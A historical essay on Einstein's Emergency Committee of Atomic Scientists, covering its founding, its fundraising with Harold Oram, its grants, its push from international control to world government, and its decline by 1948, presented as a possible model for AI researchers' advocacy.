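# Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists as a model for AI researchers' advocacy

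## What was the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, and what did it ask for?

The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists was an American organisation that set out in 1946 to teach the public about atomic weapons and raise money for that work. Albert Einstein chaired it until it dissolved in 1951. Its trustees were well-known physicists and chemists, most of whom had helped build the bomb. They first asked for international control, which meant placing atomic materials and plants under an international authority instead of national governments. Within a year they were asking for world government, an authority above nations with enough power to prevent war. Some of the scientists who founded modern AI now warn the public about their own field, and the committee is an early example of eminent researchers doing this together, with an office and a budget.

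### Private appeals and public groups

Scientists first tried to persuade governments in private. Von Hippel (2024) recounts in *Not just Oppenheimer* that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill in the summer of 1944 and urged them to approach Stalin about the bomb before an arms race began. Roosevelt showed interest, but Churchill vetoed the idea and told his science adviser that Bohr ought to be locked up.

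In June 1945 a group at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, wrote the Franck Report, named after its chairman, James Franck. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, was one of the seven signatories. They argued that a surprise attack on Japanese cities would make an arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable, and proposed a demonstration before representatives of the United Nations instead. The government committee that received the report asked four senior physicists whether any demonstration could match a real attack in bringing about surrender, and they could propose none. Von Hippel objects that this question left out the arms race, the report's subject. Szilard then drafted a petition to President Truman against using the bomb, and about 70 colleagues signed it. The petition went through army channels,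 and Truman probably never saw it.

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and they formed groups at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. The groups united over the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which they read as handing atomic research to the military. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a history thesis from the University of Oregon, says that by the end of that month people from every major project laboratory had met in Washington to found a national body. This body soon became the Federation of American Scientists, the movement's membership and lobbying organisation. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and the CIO, a federation of trade unions, all supported the campaign for civilian control. The bill stalled, and in August 1946 Truman signed a law that put atomic energy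 under a civilian commission.

The movement had won its first fight with very few famous people. Of the 23 delegates at its Washington office in November 1945, Drueding counts only six who were 35 or older. The wartime leaders whom officials already consulted stayed out, and three of them, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, had signed a letter urging Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly. The younger scientists also had research posts to return to, and the movement needed money for offices, speakers and pamphlets. In an interview quoted in UC San Diego's *After the War*, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later recalled that Szilard wanted a separate organisation of distinguished scientists to raise money and persuaded Einstein to head it.

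### The founding and the trustees

Einstein made the first public appeal in May 1946. He asked for $200,000 and warned that "a new type of thinking is essential if mankind is to survive", a line Drueding puts at the head of her thesis. The organisers incorporated the committee in New Jersey on 6 August 1946, the first anniversary of Hiroshima. Its *Certificate of Incorporation* lists modest legal purposes: to advance beneficial uses of atomic energy, to spread knowledge about it so that citizens could settle policy intelligently, and to collect and give out money for those ends. The certificate does not mention international control or world government.

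On 17 November the committee held a press conference at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Einstein worked, and opened a campaign for $1,000,000. Einstein said there that the effort came from the heavy responsibility physicists had taken on by creating the bomb, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). In his fundraising letter of 22 January 1947, Einstein (1947) wrote that there was no secret and no defence, and that control could come only through the "aroused understanding and insistence of the peoples of the world". The committee would therefore use the money to inform Americans, who would then press for the right policy. He did not explain how opinion in the United States would move the Soviet government.

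The letterhead from that January lists eight trustees, five of whom had worked on the bomb: Einstein, the chemist Harold Urey (vice-chairman), Bethe, Thorfin Hogness, Philip Morse, Linus Pauling, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf.

- Urey had joined the government's uranium committee in its early reorganisation, as OSTI's *S1 Committee* records, and went on to direct work on separating uranium isotopes at Columbia University.
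- Szilard had designed the first reactor with Enrico Fermi at Chicago, and Hogness had worked there as a chemist.
- Bethe and Weisskopf had both been theorists at Los Alamos.

Pauling and Morse had done other war research. Einstein, the most famous atomic scientist in America, had signed the 1939 letter that alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, but the army thought him a security risk and kept him out of the project to build it.

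The committee's own papers show that its board changed over time, though some accounts describe a fixed board of eight. The physicist Edward Condon belonged to the founding group but resigned in August 1946 because he held a government post as director of the National Bureau of Standards. Pauling joined only that October, when Urey wrote that he wanted trustees who would "seriously consider" how to spend the money. The *Princeton Alumni Weekly* called the committee a nine-man group in November, probably because it counted Selig Hecht, a Columbia biophysicist who was honorary vice-chairman but not a board member. By March 1948 the letterhead listed eleven names. Bethe had left, and Harrison Brown, Reuben Gustavson, Joseph Mayer and Frederick Seitz had joined.

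### Six statements that "all scientists" accepted

At the Princeton press conference the committee published six statements, which it presented as facts that all scientists accepted. In paraphrase:

1. Atomic bombs are now cheap to make in large numbers, and they will become more destructive.
2. There is no military defence against them, and nobody should expect one.
3. Other nations can rediscover the American processes by themselves.
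4. Preparing for atomic war is futile, and the attempt would ruin the social order.
5. If war breaks out, the combatants will use atomic bombs, which will surely destroy civilisation.
6. The only solution is international control of atomic energy and, ultimately, the elimination of war.

These trustees had real expertise in production costs, defences and secret processes. Statements 4 to 6 depend on how governments behave, and winning a Nobel prize in chemistry doesn't give someone special knowledge of that. Critics repeatedly asked the movement's scientists to stick to established fact. Drueding finds that they were unable or unwilling to separate fact from opinion, though she also describes later memos, written as anti-communist pressure grew, in which the movement told its members to distinguish opinion from science.

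The technical claims have mostly held up. Bombs did become more destructive. The American Bravo test of 1954 released 15 megatons, about a thousand times the Hiroshima explosion. "In large numbers" was wrong in 1946, when the United States had about nine bombs, a figure the government kept secret, but it was right as a forecast, because each superpower was later on its way to 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles alone.

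The claim about defence has also held up. After the Johnson administration decided in 1967 to deploy missile interceptors, Bethe, by then a government adviser, and the physicist Richard Garwin published the many ways an attacker could fool the radars, such as using decoys. A 1972 treaty, tightened in 1974, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to one site each, with 100 interceptors. Defences have since improved and may stop a few missiles, but no country has one that could stop a large attack.

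The Soviet bomb test of August 1949 is imperfect evidence for the committee's view on secrecy, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki weapon. According to von Hippel, the scientists answered at the time that the secret that mattered was that such a bomb could work at all, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. France's test of its own bomb in 1960 is better evidence for the committee.

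The political claims are harder to judge. Both superpowers prepared for atomic war on an enormous scale, and their societies survived doing so. Whether the preparation was futile depends on whether one thinks deterrence (the threat of retaliation) kept the peace. Einstein soon softened his position. The National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein* reproduces a letter of 29 November 1947 that he sent with his article "Atomic War or Peace". In the article he accepted that the United States had to make and stockpile bombs to deter an atomic attack, so long as deterrence was their only purpose. Such stockpiling is a form of preparedness, so his position is hard to reconcile with the fourth statement.

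Taken literally, the fifth statement is false, because nuclear powers have fought in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere without using the bomb. The trustees presumably meant a general war between great powers that both had it, and no such war has happened. The international control and the end to war in the sixth statement have not come about either. Instead there have been treaties on testing and missiles, large arsenals, and about eighty years in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war. This record may refute the sixth statement, or it may reflect luck that has not yet run out. Mian (2015) is closer to the second reading, arguing in *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* that the world has accepted what the early scientists taught about the danger, but that the prospects for disarmament look grim without the insistent public they thought necessary.

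### The Baruch Plan

When the committee first asked for international control, a proposal for it was already under consideration. In March 1946 a group of advisers to the State Department, with Oppenheimer as its most influential scientist, had recommended an international authority that would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant capable of producing bomb material. They argued that no nation should run the dangerous plants at all, because inspectors could not easily tell a peaceful national plant from the first stage of a weapons programme.

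Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a version of this to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock, but only after the control system was working, and the change would come in stages.

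Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls, with the veto intact. The commission approved the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet consent.

Moscow had several reasons to refuse. Under the staged plan, the United States would keep its bombs for some years while the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspectors and gave up its own programme. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could not block punishments chosen by a body in which countries friendly to the United States had a comfortable majority. An authority that owned atomic plants would also have had a say over part of Soviet industry. And Stalin had already decided to pursue a bomb, giving the Soviet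 project after Hiroshima the kind of priority the American one had during the war. A softer plan might have failed too. The record is consistent both with the view that Baruch's terms were to blame and with the view that Stalin would have rejected any inspection.

The committee leaned towards the American side. TIME's *ATOMIC AGE* (1947) reported Urey as saying in June 1947 that atomic scientists generally approved of the United States plan and did not think the Soviet alternative workable. He also said that the talks had made no progress and would make none.

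### From international control to world government

If the talks could not succeed, the committee needed something else to ask for. Einstein explained the change in a letter to donors, which he circulated to the other trustees in July 1947. He argued that no great nation would give up a military advantage while a third world war seemed possible. America had the bomb and the Soviet Union was working on its own. Once hostile blocs both had atomic weapons, fear would destroy any remaining hope of peace. Negotiations limited to atomic energy therefore could not produce a lasting solution. Nations first had to stop expecting war, and on this view only an authority above them could make that possible.

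The trustees had published the conclusion on 30 June, after a weekend meeting in Princeton. Dickinson College's *Letter from Albert Einstein for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists* describes a copy of the printed statement, "The Last Hour Before Midnight", which appealed for "A Higher Realism" in the approach to international agreement. The trustees called for a supranational government with enough power to keep the peace. They asked whether this was realistic and answered that nothing less was realistic.

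Einstein, as chairman, pushed the trustees towards world government, as did events in the United Nations. *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*, from Teaching Social Studies, records that he told an interviewer in September 1945 that world government was the only salvation for civilisation, and that he repeated the case in January 1946. He made both statements before the committee existed and before Baruch presented his plan. The plan's failure may have persuaded some of his colleagues to take the same view. The minutes of a trustees' meeting on 31 January 1947 record a full day's discussion of national policy, with Thomas Finletter, a lawyer and advocate of world federation, among the guests.

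A writer in *TIME* complained that the scientists had examined the political realism of their proposal no further than Einstein's remark that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of the people on earth, an estimate that nobody could check scientifically. The objection is fair, because a terrible danger is a reason to want world government but not evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union would join one. The trustees' best reply is that a slim chance is worth pursuing when every alternative ends in catastrophe. That reply depends on the alternatives being as bad as they claimed. Urey expected a Soviet stockpile within eight years, sooner if the Russians were lucky, and believed war would then be inevitable. The first Soviet test came after about two years, and the war he predicted did not follow.

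### Einstein and the four Soviet scientists

In October 1947 Einstein set out a more detailed plan in an open letter to the United Nations General Assembly. He wanted the Assembly to gain authority over the Security Council, where the veto blocked action. He also wanted voters to elect the Assembly's delegates directly, so that the delegates would answer to their consciences more than to their governments. If the Soviet Union refused to take part, he thought the other countries should form a partial world government covering at least two-thirds of the world's main industrial areas. This government should remain open to the Soviet Union on equal terms and should not act as an alliance against countries outside it.

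Four Soviet scientists answered in a Moscow magazine that November: Sergei Vavilov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Aleksandr Frumkin, Abram Ioffe and Nikolai Semyonov. They treated Einstein as sincere but mistaken. The Soviet people, they wrote, had defended their independence against foreign armies after the revolution and again in the recent war, and he was now asking them to give it up voluntarily. They argued that in a world where capitalist firms owned most industry, a world government would be a signboard for those firms' supremacy. Direct elections would not help, they said, because money and unequal rights already corrupted elections in many of the countries that would take part. They took the plan to proceed without the Soviet Union as proof of where the scheme led, and thought it would help the enemies of peace.

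Einstein's reply appeared in early 1948 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the movement's Chicago magazine. He conceded that Soviet mistrust had understandable causes in the country's history, and he agreed that capitalism had failed to solve grave economic problems. But he argued that socialism would not by itself prevent war. He found it odd that people so opposed to economic anarchy should defend anarchy among nations, since unlimited sovereignty left every state free to pursue its aims by force. He said that avoiding total destruction had to come before any other goal.

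Einstein's point about sovereignty is a strong one, and the Soviet scientists did not address it. Their own strongest point was that communist states would be a permanent minority in the assembly he described, and he said little about what would protect them there. The same worry about being outvoted had counted against the Baruch Plan, and it was more serious under a world government because the majority would decide about far more than uranium. We also cannot know how freely the four were writing, since no Soviet scientist could safely have endorsed Einstein's plan in print in 1947.

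The trustees reprinted the exchange for possible donors. In the covering letter, drafted for Urey's signature in March 1948, the key question was whether the Russians were sincerely seeking workable terms of control or delaying in the hope of international chaos. None of the six statements of 1946 had mentioned Soviet intentions.

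## How did the committee raise and spend its money, and what did it achieve?

According to the covering letter of March 1948, a request for money, supporters had subscribed almost $500,000, half of the committee's target. By May, at least 15,000 Americans had given. Harold Oram, a professional fundraiser in New York, ran the campaign.

Oram had begun raising money before the committee legally existed. In the spring of 1946 he sent out appeals over Einstein's name on behalf of the National Committee on Atomic Information, a Washington body that linked the scientists with civic groups, and the money went there. Szilard objected, writing to Einstein that people who ask for money in their own name take on moral and legal responsibilities, and that he would not join a committee that acted as a "dummy". The committee's incorporation in August addressed his objection, because the trustees now held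 the money and voted on the grants themselves.

### The contract with Oram

Oram and Joseph Schaffner, the committee's executive director, signed a contract on 2 October 1946. Oram's firm would charge $7,500 for every $300,000 it raised. It would also bill the committee for its expenses, but fee and expenses together could not exceed 10% of the total. Postage, telegrams and printing came on top, and Oram hoped to keep these under $60,000 over a campaign of two years. For the full $1,000,000 the sum works out as follows:

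- Fee: $1,000,000 ÷ $300,000 × $7,500 = $25,000.
- The firm's expenses: up to $75,000, which brings fee and expenses to the limit of $100,000.
- Postage, telegrams and printing: about $60,000.

The campaign would then cost at most about $160,000, or 16%, and leave $840,000 for education. But $60,000 of that cost was an estimate, not a limit, so the total could be higher. Schaffner still thought the offer was fair. It allowed 10%, while Oram's earlier contract with the National Committee had allowed about 17%, and Schaffner told the trustees he had not wanted to haggle. By January 1947 Oram was asking to revise the terms.

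Oram also said that his success would depend on the trustees speaking at meetings and helping with the literature. Schaffner reminded each of them that they had in effect promised to do so.

### What came in

The fundraising campaign began with wealthy donors. A luncheon in Princeton on the day of the November press conference brought in about $75,000 by the end of the month. One guest, Henrietta Durham of Berkeley, gave $5,000 and went home to organise a similar event in San Francisco, where her group hoped to raise another $75,000.

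The campaign was hard to expand because it relied on personal appearances by a few professors who still had jobs to do. The San Francisco organisers particularly wanted Urey, but he had classes to teach in Chicago and pointed out that the trip would take a week. In March 1947, after he had stopped sleeping properly, his doctors told him to keep out of political work for six months, and he withdrew. The same month, a trustee of the Rice Institute in Houston declined to organise a group there, saying that the institute's building programme took all his time.

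The committee could raise money by letter without a trustee being present. An appeal in August 1947 raised about $30,000 in a little over three weeks. In November the committee sent 90,000 letters over Einstein's signature, and Oram expected them to raise at least $25,000, or about 28 cents a letter. On one Friday in December, just over 200 people sent a total of $2,300, roughly $11 each.

Oram had aimed for $25,000 a month from the autumn of 1947. The accounts for July to December show contributions of about $98,000, or about $16,000 a month. The half-million dollars in the March letter is a fundraiser's figure and may include pledges as well as cash, so it is best treated as an upper estimate. Oram later wrote to the trustees that he regretted the campaign had not reached its $1 million goal.

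### How tax exemption shaped the grants

Large donors wanted to deduct their gifts from taxable income, so the committee needed a ruling from the Treasury. According to Schaffner, the test was whether an organisation had an immediate legislative programme. In the autumn of 1946, Bethe wrote that he was uneasy about asking for money without knowing exactly how the committee would use it. Schaffner explained the test to him and said that the lack of a political programme was their one great chance of a favourable ruling. The Treasury granted the exemption on 27 December.

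The ruling created a problem because the trustees had voted on 16 November to give $3,350 a month for six months to the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied Congress. Their lawyers then advised them to give the money to a purely educational body that could qualify for exemption, but none existed. After months of argument, a group of scientists met in Washington in January 1947 and set up the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education. E. Everet Minett of Oak Ridge, who later ran the committee's office, became its chairman. On 1 February the trustees withdrew the Federation's grant and gave the new association the same total of $20,100, with $6,700 at once and $3,350 a month for four months.

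The amount stayed the same, but the recipient could no longer spend it on lobbying. The new association sent out speakers, held conferences and wrote to schools. The restriction hurt the movement, because lobbying had won its one clear victory, the law on civilian control. The harm may have been small in early 1947, when the scientists had no comparable bill to fight over. It grew as the year went on, because the Federation ran short of money while the committee was raising thousands of dollars a week that it could not pass on for political work.

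### Grants to local groups and the *Bulletin*

The trustees made most of their other decisions that winter at the same meeting, which ran from 30 January to 1 February. They raised the *Bulletin*'s grant from $1,000 to $1,500 a month and doubled the Cambridge scientists' grant to $400. They also granted groups in Chicago, Oak Ridge and northern California a further $500 a month each for four months, provided the committee could meet its earlier commitments first. A committee in Berkeley that wrote to scientists abroad received $5,000.

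The trustees had also considered opening offices overseas. Hogness reported that atomic scientists were unlikely to get passports for such work, so the foreign campaign had to rely on letters. That left the trustees with almost no way to reach the public in the Soviet Union, whose government would have to agree to any system of control.

The committee promised its largest sum to the Advertising Council, a non-profit body through which American companies and broadcasters gave free advertising to public causes. The Council had asked for $100,000, mainly to print and post a simple illustrated booklet, with a first edition of 500,000 copies at five cents each. Radio programmes would offer the booklet to listeners. The Council's president told Schaffner that a campaign on traffic accidents had obtained $24 worth of free space and time for every dollar spent on materials.

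The trustees offered $50,000, with conditions. Their lawyers had to confirm that the payment would not endanger the tax exemption, and their treasurer had to confirm that the committee could afford it. The Council could not send out anything on atomic energy without the committee's approval, and a majority of the trustees had to approve the booklet. Only $2,000 was available immediately, for preparing drafts.

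Szilard voted against and asked the secretary to record his vote in the minutes, which don't include his reason. It may have been the Council's closeness to the government. The Council's policy was to explain the United States' proposals for international control, and it had rewritten its fact sheet to include changes from the State Department and Baruch's staff. The trustees' power to approve the text would have guarded against this, but it would also have slowed the work. The accounts for the second half of 1947 show no payment to the Council.

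Einstein had doubts about mass education. In June 1947 he told a few colleagues that the committee should not put much effort into reaching the masses, adding, "You must not use razor blades for chopping wood." He preferred occasional public statements and long discussions with influential people. But the committee had raised its money for public education, and the groups it supported were already hiring staff.

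The half-year accounts show how the trustees balanced these aims. The figures below are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Spending, July–December 1947 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Association of Scientists for Atomic Education | $23,700 |
| National Committee on Atomic Information | $19,700 |
| Atomic Scientists of Chicago, including the *Bulletin* | $16,000 |
| Lecture tour by Henry Usborne, a British MP who campaigned for world government | $3,000 |
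| Two studies of public opinion | $600 |
| Literature and mailings | $20,900 |
| Conferences and meetings | $6,000 |
| Administration | $14,800 |
| Fundraising | $10,600 |
| **Total** | **$115,300** |

Slightly more than half of the money went to other groups. Recorded fundraising costs were about 11% of income, below the 16% Schaffner had forecast. However, the accounts class all literature and mailings as education, and many of the mailings were appeals for money. If that whole line is counted as fundraising, the share rises to 32%. The true figure is somewhere in between, since a letter that enclosed an article by Einstein both educated readers and asked for money.

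The groups' work was useful but small. In eleven weeks the New York branch of the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education arranged twenty-odd talks to about 3,850 people, on a budget that averaged $412 a month. The association also set aside $3,500 to send a teaching guide to 30,000 school superintendents, principals and teachers. The groups had few sources of income besides the committee's grants, and when the committee cut those grants at the end of 1947, the New York branch dismissed the secretary who arranged its speakers.

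### Civilian control, the *Bulletin* and international control

The committee cannot take credit for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States. Truman signed the law on 1 August 1946, five days before the committee incorporated. Some of the money from Einstein's spring appeal may have helped the campaign in its last weeks, through the National Committee, but the younger scientists had done the main work the previous winter.

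The *Bulletin* is a much better candidate. It was just over a year old when the trustees raised its grant, and Minett described the $1,500 a month as covering its operating deficit. In June 1947 Szilard and two other trustees proposed buying up to 5,000 copies at cost to send to donors, and putting this ahead of every other grant. By the summer of 1948 the trustees were urging the magazine to form a wider board of sponsors to take their place. It outlived the committee and still publishes, though only online. The committee paid during the years when the magazine could not support itself, though another patron might have stepped in if it hadn't.

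The committee did not achieve its main aim, international control of atomic energy. Its money could hardly have changed that, because the Soviet government could still have refused even if the committee had fully persuaded the American public.

### Did the campaign change public opinion?

At first, the scientists faced a public that largely supported the bomb. *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021) cites polling from the days after Hiroshima in which more than 80% of Americans approved of the bombing. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought it a good thing that scientists had developed the bomb fell from 69% in September 1945 to 55% two years later, while the share who thought it a bad thing rose from 17% to 38%.

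It is hard to say how much of this the committee caused. Many others were also speaking out about the bomb, and John Hersey's reporting from Hiroshima appeared in August 1946 and reached a huge audience before the million-dollar campaign had begun. People who regretted the bomb also didn't necessarily support international control, since someone could wish that nobody had invented it and still want the United States to have more bombs than any other country.

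The historian Paul Boyer thought this was roughly what happened. In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), he argued that the scientists' use of fear backfired. They had frightened people to win support for international control, and when the talks failed, the fear remained and helped build support for American nuclear superiority. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, gives the campaigners more credit, arguing that popular pressure helped restrain governments from using nuclear weapons again.

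The committee's own papers give Boyer some support. In June 1947 the directors of the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education discussed whether their programme was encouraging a movement for preventive war, meaning an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb. They decided to continue the programme. That December Minett told Einstein that a large part of the public already accepted preventive war as a conditional solution, and he passed on a colleague's suggestion that the next fundraising appeal should argue against it.

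In May 1948, Fred Moore, a Houston lawyer, wrote to Einstein in reply to one of the committee's mailings. He rejected the claim that international control was the only solution, and said he would accept control only if the United States and the British Commonwealth dominated it. Urey wrote back to ask which passages had given Moore such a wrong impression of the committee, because other readers might be drawing the same conclusions.

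This is thin evidence, since Minett was giving an impression and Moore was one man. The trustees could have found out more, but they spent about half of one per cent of the half-year's total on two opinion studies, one of them a $400 grant to Columbia University for work on poll questions. That was strangely little for an organisation whose whole method was to change what Americans thought.

Boyer and Wittner can both be right, because the same fear could make voters want a large arsenal and presidents reluctant to use it. Einstein himself held a version of this view by November 1947, when he accepted a stockpile for deterrence alone. But a large, unused arsenal was very different from what the committee had raised money to achieve.

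### Did prestige give the scientists influence?

The analysts Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from the atomic scientists' experience that prestige and access to officials do not give scientists influence over policy. The early history fits this conclusion. Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill and changed neither man's mind. The Franck Report reached the right committee but did not persuade it. Einstein, the most famous scientist alive, could raise money and get press coverage, but he could not influence the negotiations at the United Nations.

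Mian and colleagues agree that the wartime efforts all failed, but list later ones that succeeded. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thousands of scientists, led by Pauling, gave technical support to a public that already wanted to end atmospheric nuclear tests because they were spreading radioactive fallout around the world. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned such tests in 1963. A few years later, the US Army proposed to put nuclear-armed missile interceptors in the suburbs, and people objected. Congress then listened to the scientists' case that such defences were easy to defeat, and the 1972 treaty on missile defence followed.

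These cases shared several features that the committee's campaign lacked. Fallout and suburban missile sites were dangers close to home, and the public was already angry about them. The scientists made narrow requests, and the argument depended on questions they could answer better than anyone else, such as what fallout does to the body or whether a decoy can fool a radar. Both treaties also suited the governments that signed them. Neither required a state to give up its weapons or open its territory to inspectors, and the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests.

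Mian and colleagues are not neutral judges, because they founded a coalition of physicists that lobbies Congress on nuclear weapons. The treaties had other causes too. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened the American and Soviet leaders into looking for agreements, and missile defence was expensive and might not have worked. Their most recent example is also hard to credit to physicists alone. In late 2020 the coalition's members, then about 250, made some 400 contacts with Congress to support extending an arms treaty with Russia and oppose $10 million for preparing new nuclear tests. The coalition got both outcomes, but Mian and colleagues describe its effort as one small part of a larger campaign.

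Even allowing for this, the later cases show that Burja and Lerangis's rule is too broad. In 1972 the scientists gave Congress a technical reason to doubt a system it was funding, and Congress acted on it. But the later cases don't refute Burja and Lerangis's doubts about prestige. Pauling and Bethe, both former trustees of the committee, took part in the later campaigns, and neither was ever as famous as Einstein, its chairman. They did better than he did because they asked for much less, from governments that had their own reasons to agree.

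## Why did the committee stop?

The committee took more than three years to close, so accounts date its end differently. In May 1948 Harold Oram, its fundraiser, advised the trustees to stop asking for money at the end of June. Late that year they concluded that educating the public was "a long-range task which cannot be solved on an emergency basis". After doing little for some time, they held a final meeting at Einstein's house on 8 September 1951, and the corporation legally dissolved on 10 October. SNAC's archival directory entry, *Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists*, gives September 1951 as the end, while Mian and colleagues give only the year. The decision that ended most of the committee's work came in 1948, so an explanation of why it stopped has to fit that date.

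### Oram's memos of May 1948

On 19 May 1948 Oram wrote to Harrison Brown, a chemist who had become the committee's executive vice-chairman. He said that over the past year the trustees had come to disagree about how to advance the committee's purposes and could not take a public position on the great issues of the day. He thought this made effective fundraising impossible, because an appeal of this kind consisted of presenting a point of view. He suggested 30 June as the closing date so that the committee could send one more large mailing.

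Donors were still giving. Appeals that used the trustees' statement of 12 April had already brought in about $20,000 by post, and Oram expected at least $35,000 from them over the next six weeks. But only eight of the twelve trustees had signed the statement, and Oram thought it was probably the most the trustees could agree on.

In a second memo to Einstein, Urey and the other trustees, Oram described a conclusion he had reached with Eileen Fry, a colleague on the campaign who had recently died. They believed the trustees had managed to issue even their rare statements because they felt responsible for the projects they were funding. The *Bulletin* and the local groups needed money, and Oram needed a statement to raise it. He thought this was a bad reason for scientists to take a public position.

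Oram had seen the problem coming and described it to Einstein in an undated letter, probably from the middle of 1947. He wrote that the committee's difficulty was subjective, not objective. Money was still arriving at $20,000 to $30,000 a month, but the trustees had to agree on what they believed and how to teach it. If they couldn't, he said, they should give up the work, because donors had a right to know that the scientists were convinced of its importance.

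He had a motive to blame a divided board, because he had raised only about half of his target and a weak campaign would have reflected badly on him. But he was also advising a client to stop paying him, and the signatures on the April statement support his account.

### Who signed the April statement

The statement was "A Policy for Survival", which the *Bulletin* also printed. Brown, Einstein, Hogness, Mayer, Morse, Seitz, Urey and the geneticist Hermann Muller signed it. The March 1948 letterhead listed eleven trustees, and Muller was the twelfth, so the four who did not sign must have been Gustavson, Pauling, Szilard and Weisskopf.

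Three of those four had been on the board of eight in January 1947, when the committee began its big campaign. Another member of that board, Bethe, had since left. So fifteen months later, half of that board no longer supported the committee's public position. Four of the five trustees who had joined in the meantime signed, which kept the number of signatures up.

In *A Policy for Survival*, Brown, Einstein and colleagues (1948) wrote that no one had "the right to withdraw from the world of action" at such a time. They called for more public education and continued faith in the United Nations. They also suggested secret negotiations, although they deplored the need for them. John Putnam, a Cleveland lawyer who ran a campaign for world government, welcomed the statement but told Urey that his own group had found a way to do without secret talks, at least at first.

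The four who did not sign may have had different reasons, which the list of names does not show. The disagreement was also wider than the list shows, because Einstein and Urey both signed despite holding very different views of the Soviet Union.

### How should the West deal with the Soviet Union?

Urey had given up on the talks earlier than most. His article "An Alternative Course for the Control of Atomic Energy" appeared in the June 1947 issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and he began to consider a limited world government, formed by nations willing to give up some sovereignty to defend themselves against totalitarianism. He held to this idea. According to the newspaper report *World Government Only Alternative to Future Wars*, in December 1949 he told the Atlantic Union Committee, of which he was by then a director, that the countries of the new Atlantic alliance should form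 a limited political union as a first step towards a universal one.

Urey's proposed union looks similar to Einstein's partial world government, but Einstein had ruled out an alliance against the countries outside such a government, and Urey wanted his union partly to defend against one of those countries.

By the summer of 1948 Einstein was also blaming the American government for much of the tension with the Soviet Union. In a letter of 1 June to a meeting he could not attend, Einstein (1948) wrote that no vital problem made conflict between the two countries unavoidable, and that they should be able to negotiate a way to live together. He had thought until recently that the main cause of the tension was Soviet fear of foreign intervention. He changed his mind because the American government had twice in a few weeks brusquely rejected a Soviet suggestion of direct talks. He feared that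 American policy might lead to preventive war, and he thought military men had gained an unhealthy influence since 1945.

Szilard hoped for a settlement between the American and Soviet governments. In October 1947 he sent the Attorney General an article warning that if the trend continued for another six months, events would probably pass out of both governments' control. The article included an open letter urging Stalin to speak directly to the American people. Szilard consulted the Attorney General because an old law forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments.

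These positions reflected a disagreement about Soviet motives. If Moscow was acting from fear, it made sense to keep offering talks, because a union of Western states would confirm that fear. But the West had good reason to unite without Moscow if the Soviets were stalling, since further talks would only help them. The trustees could not settle this question with physics. In 1946 they could avoid it, because all of them could support international control while the United Nations was still discussing it.

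The wider movement was splitting over the same problem. The physicist Edward Teller, who had represented the Chicago scientists at the trustees' meeting in early 1947, argued that if international control was unattainable, scientists had a duty to keep the country prepared for war as well as peace.

### Which other explanations fit the dates?

*Einstein Signs a Proclamation for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists* (Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, 2010) attributes the committee's end in 1951 to the escalation of the Cold War. This explanation is too broad to be wrong, but some of the events it covers happened too late to have stopped the fundraising.

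| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July–August 1946 | Daniel Melcher loses his job at the National Committee on Atomic Information; Condon leaves the board |
| December 1946 | The Soviet Union declines to support the American approach at the United Nations |
| 1 March 1948 | A congressional subcommittee attacks Condon |
| 12 April 1948 | Eight of twelve trustees sign "A Policy for Survival" |
| May 1948 | The UN Atomic Energy Commission gives up its talks; Oram advises an end to fundraising |
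| August 1949 | First Soviet atomic test |
| January 1950 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb |

Oram wrote in 1948, before the Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb decision, so neither can explain what he wrote. The two events might have revived the committee, since he had offered to come back if the trustees could agree on a new statement of purpose. Instead, the hydrogen bomb divided the trustees again. Urey said in January 1950 that the United States should build it, and in February Einstein warned on television that it could end all life on earth.

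The deadlock at the United Nations fits the dates much better. The Soviet Union rejected a second majority report in September 1947, and in the spring of 1948 the majority decided that the Soviet counter-proposals were no basis for an agreement and that further discussion was useless. Oppenheimer (1948), in *International Control of Atomic Energy*, thought short-term success rather unlikely and called the moment "beyond advocacy". Alice Kimball Smith, the movement's leading historian, also considered the stalemate important. She added that many scientists found the Cold War world more bearable than they had expected, and that those who became government advisers could now influence policy from inside.

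But the deadlock was well over a year old when Oram wrote, and the committee had raised a great deal of money in that time. Other campaigners were still finding support. Putnam's group in Cleveland, Workers for World Security, asked people to sign a pledge in favour of world government. Its trustees included the mayor, the governor of Ohio, bankers and union leaders. In April 1948 Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, wrote that he entirely agreed with its purpose, and the premier of Bombay offered half a million signatures. The pledge left all questions of form and detail to statesmen, so people who disagreed about them could still sign it. A committee of experts could less easily leave those questions open, because its supporters wanted to know what the scientists thought governments should do.

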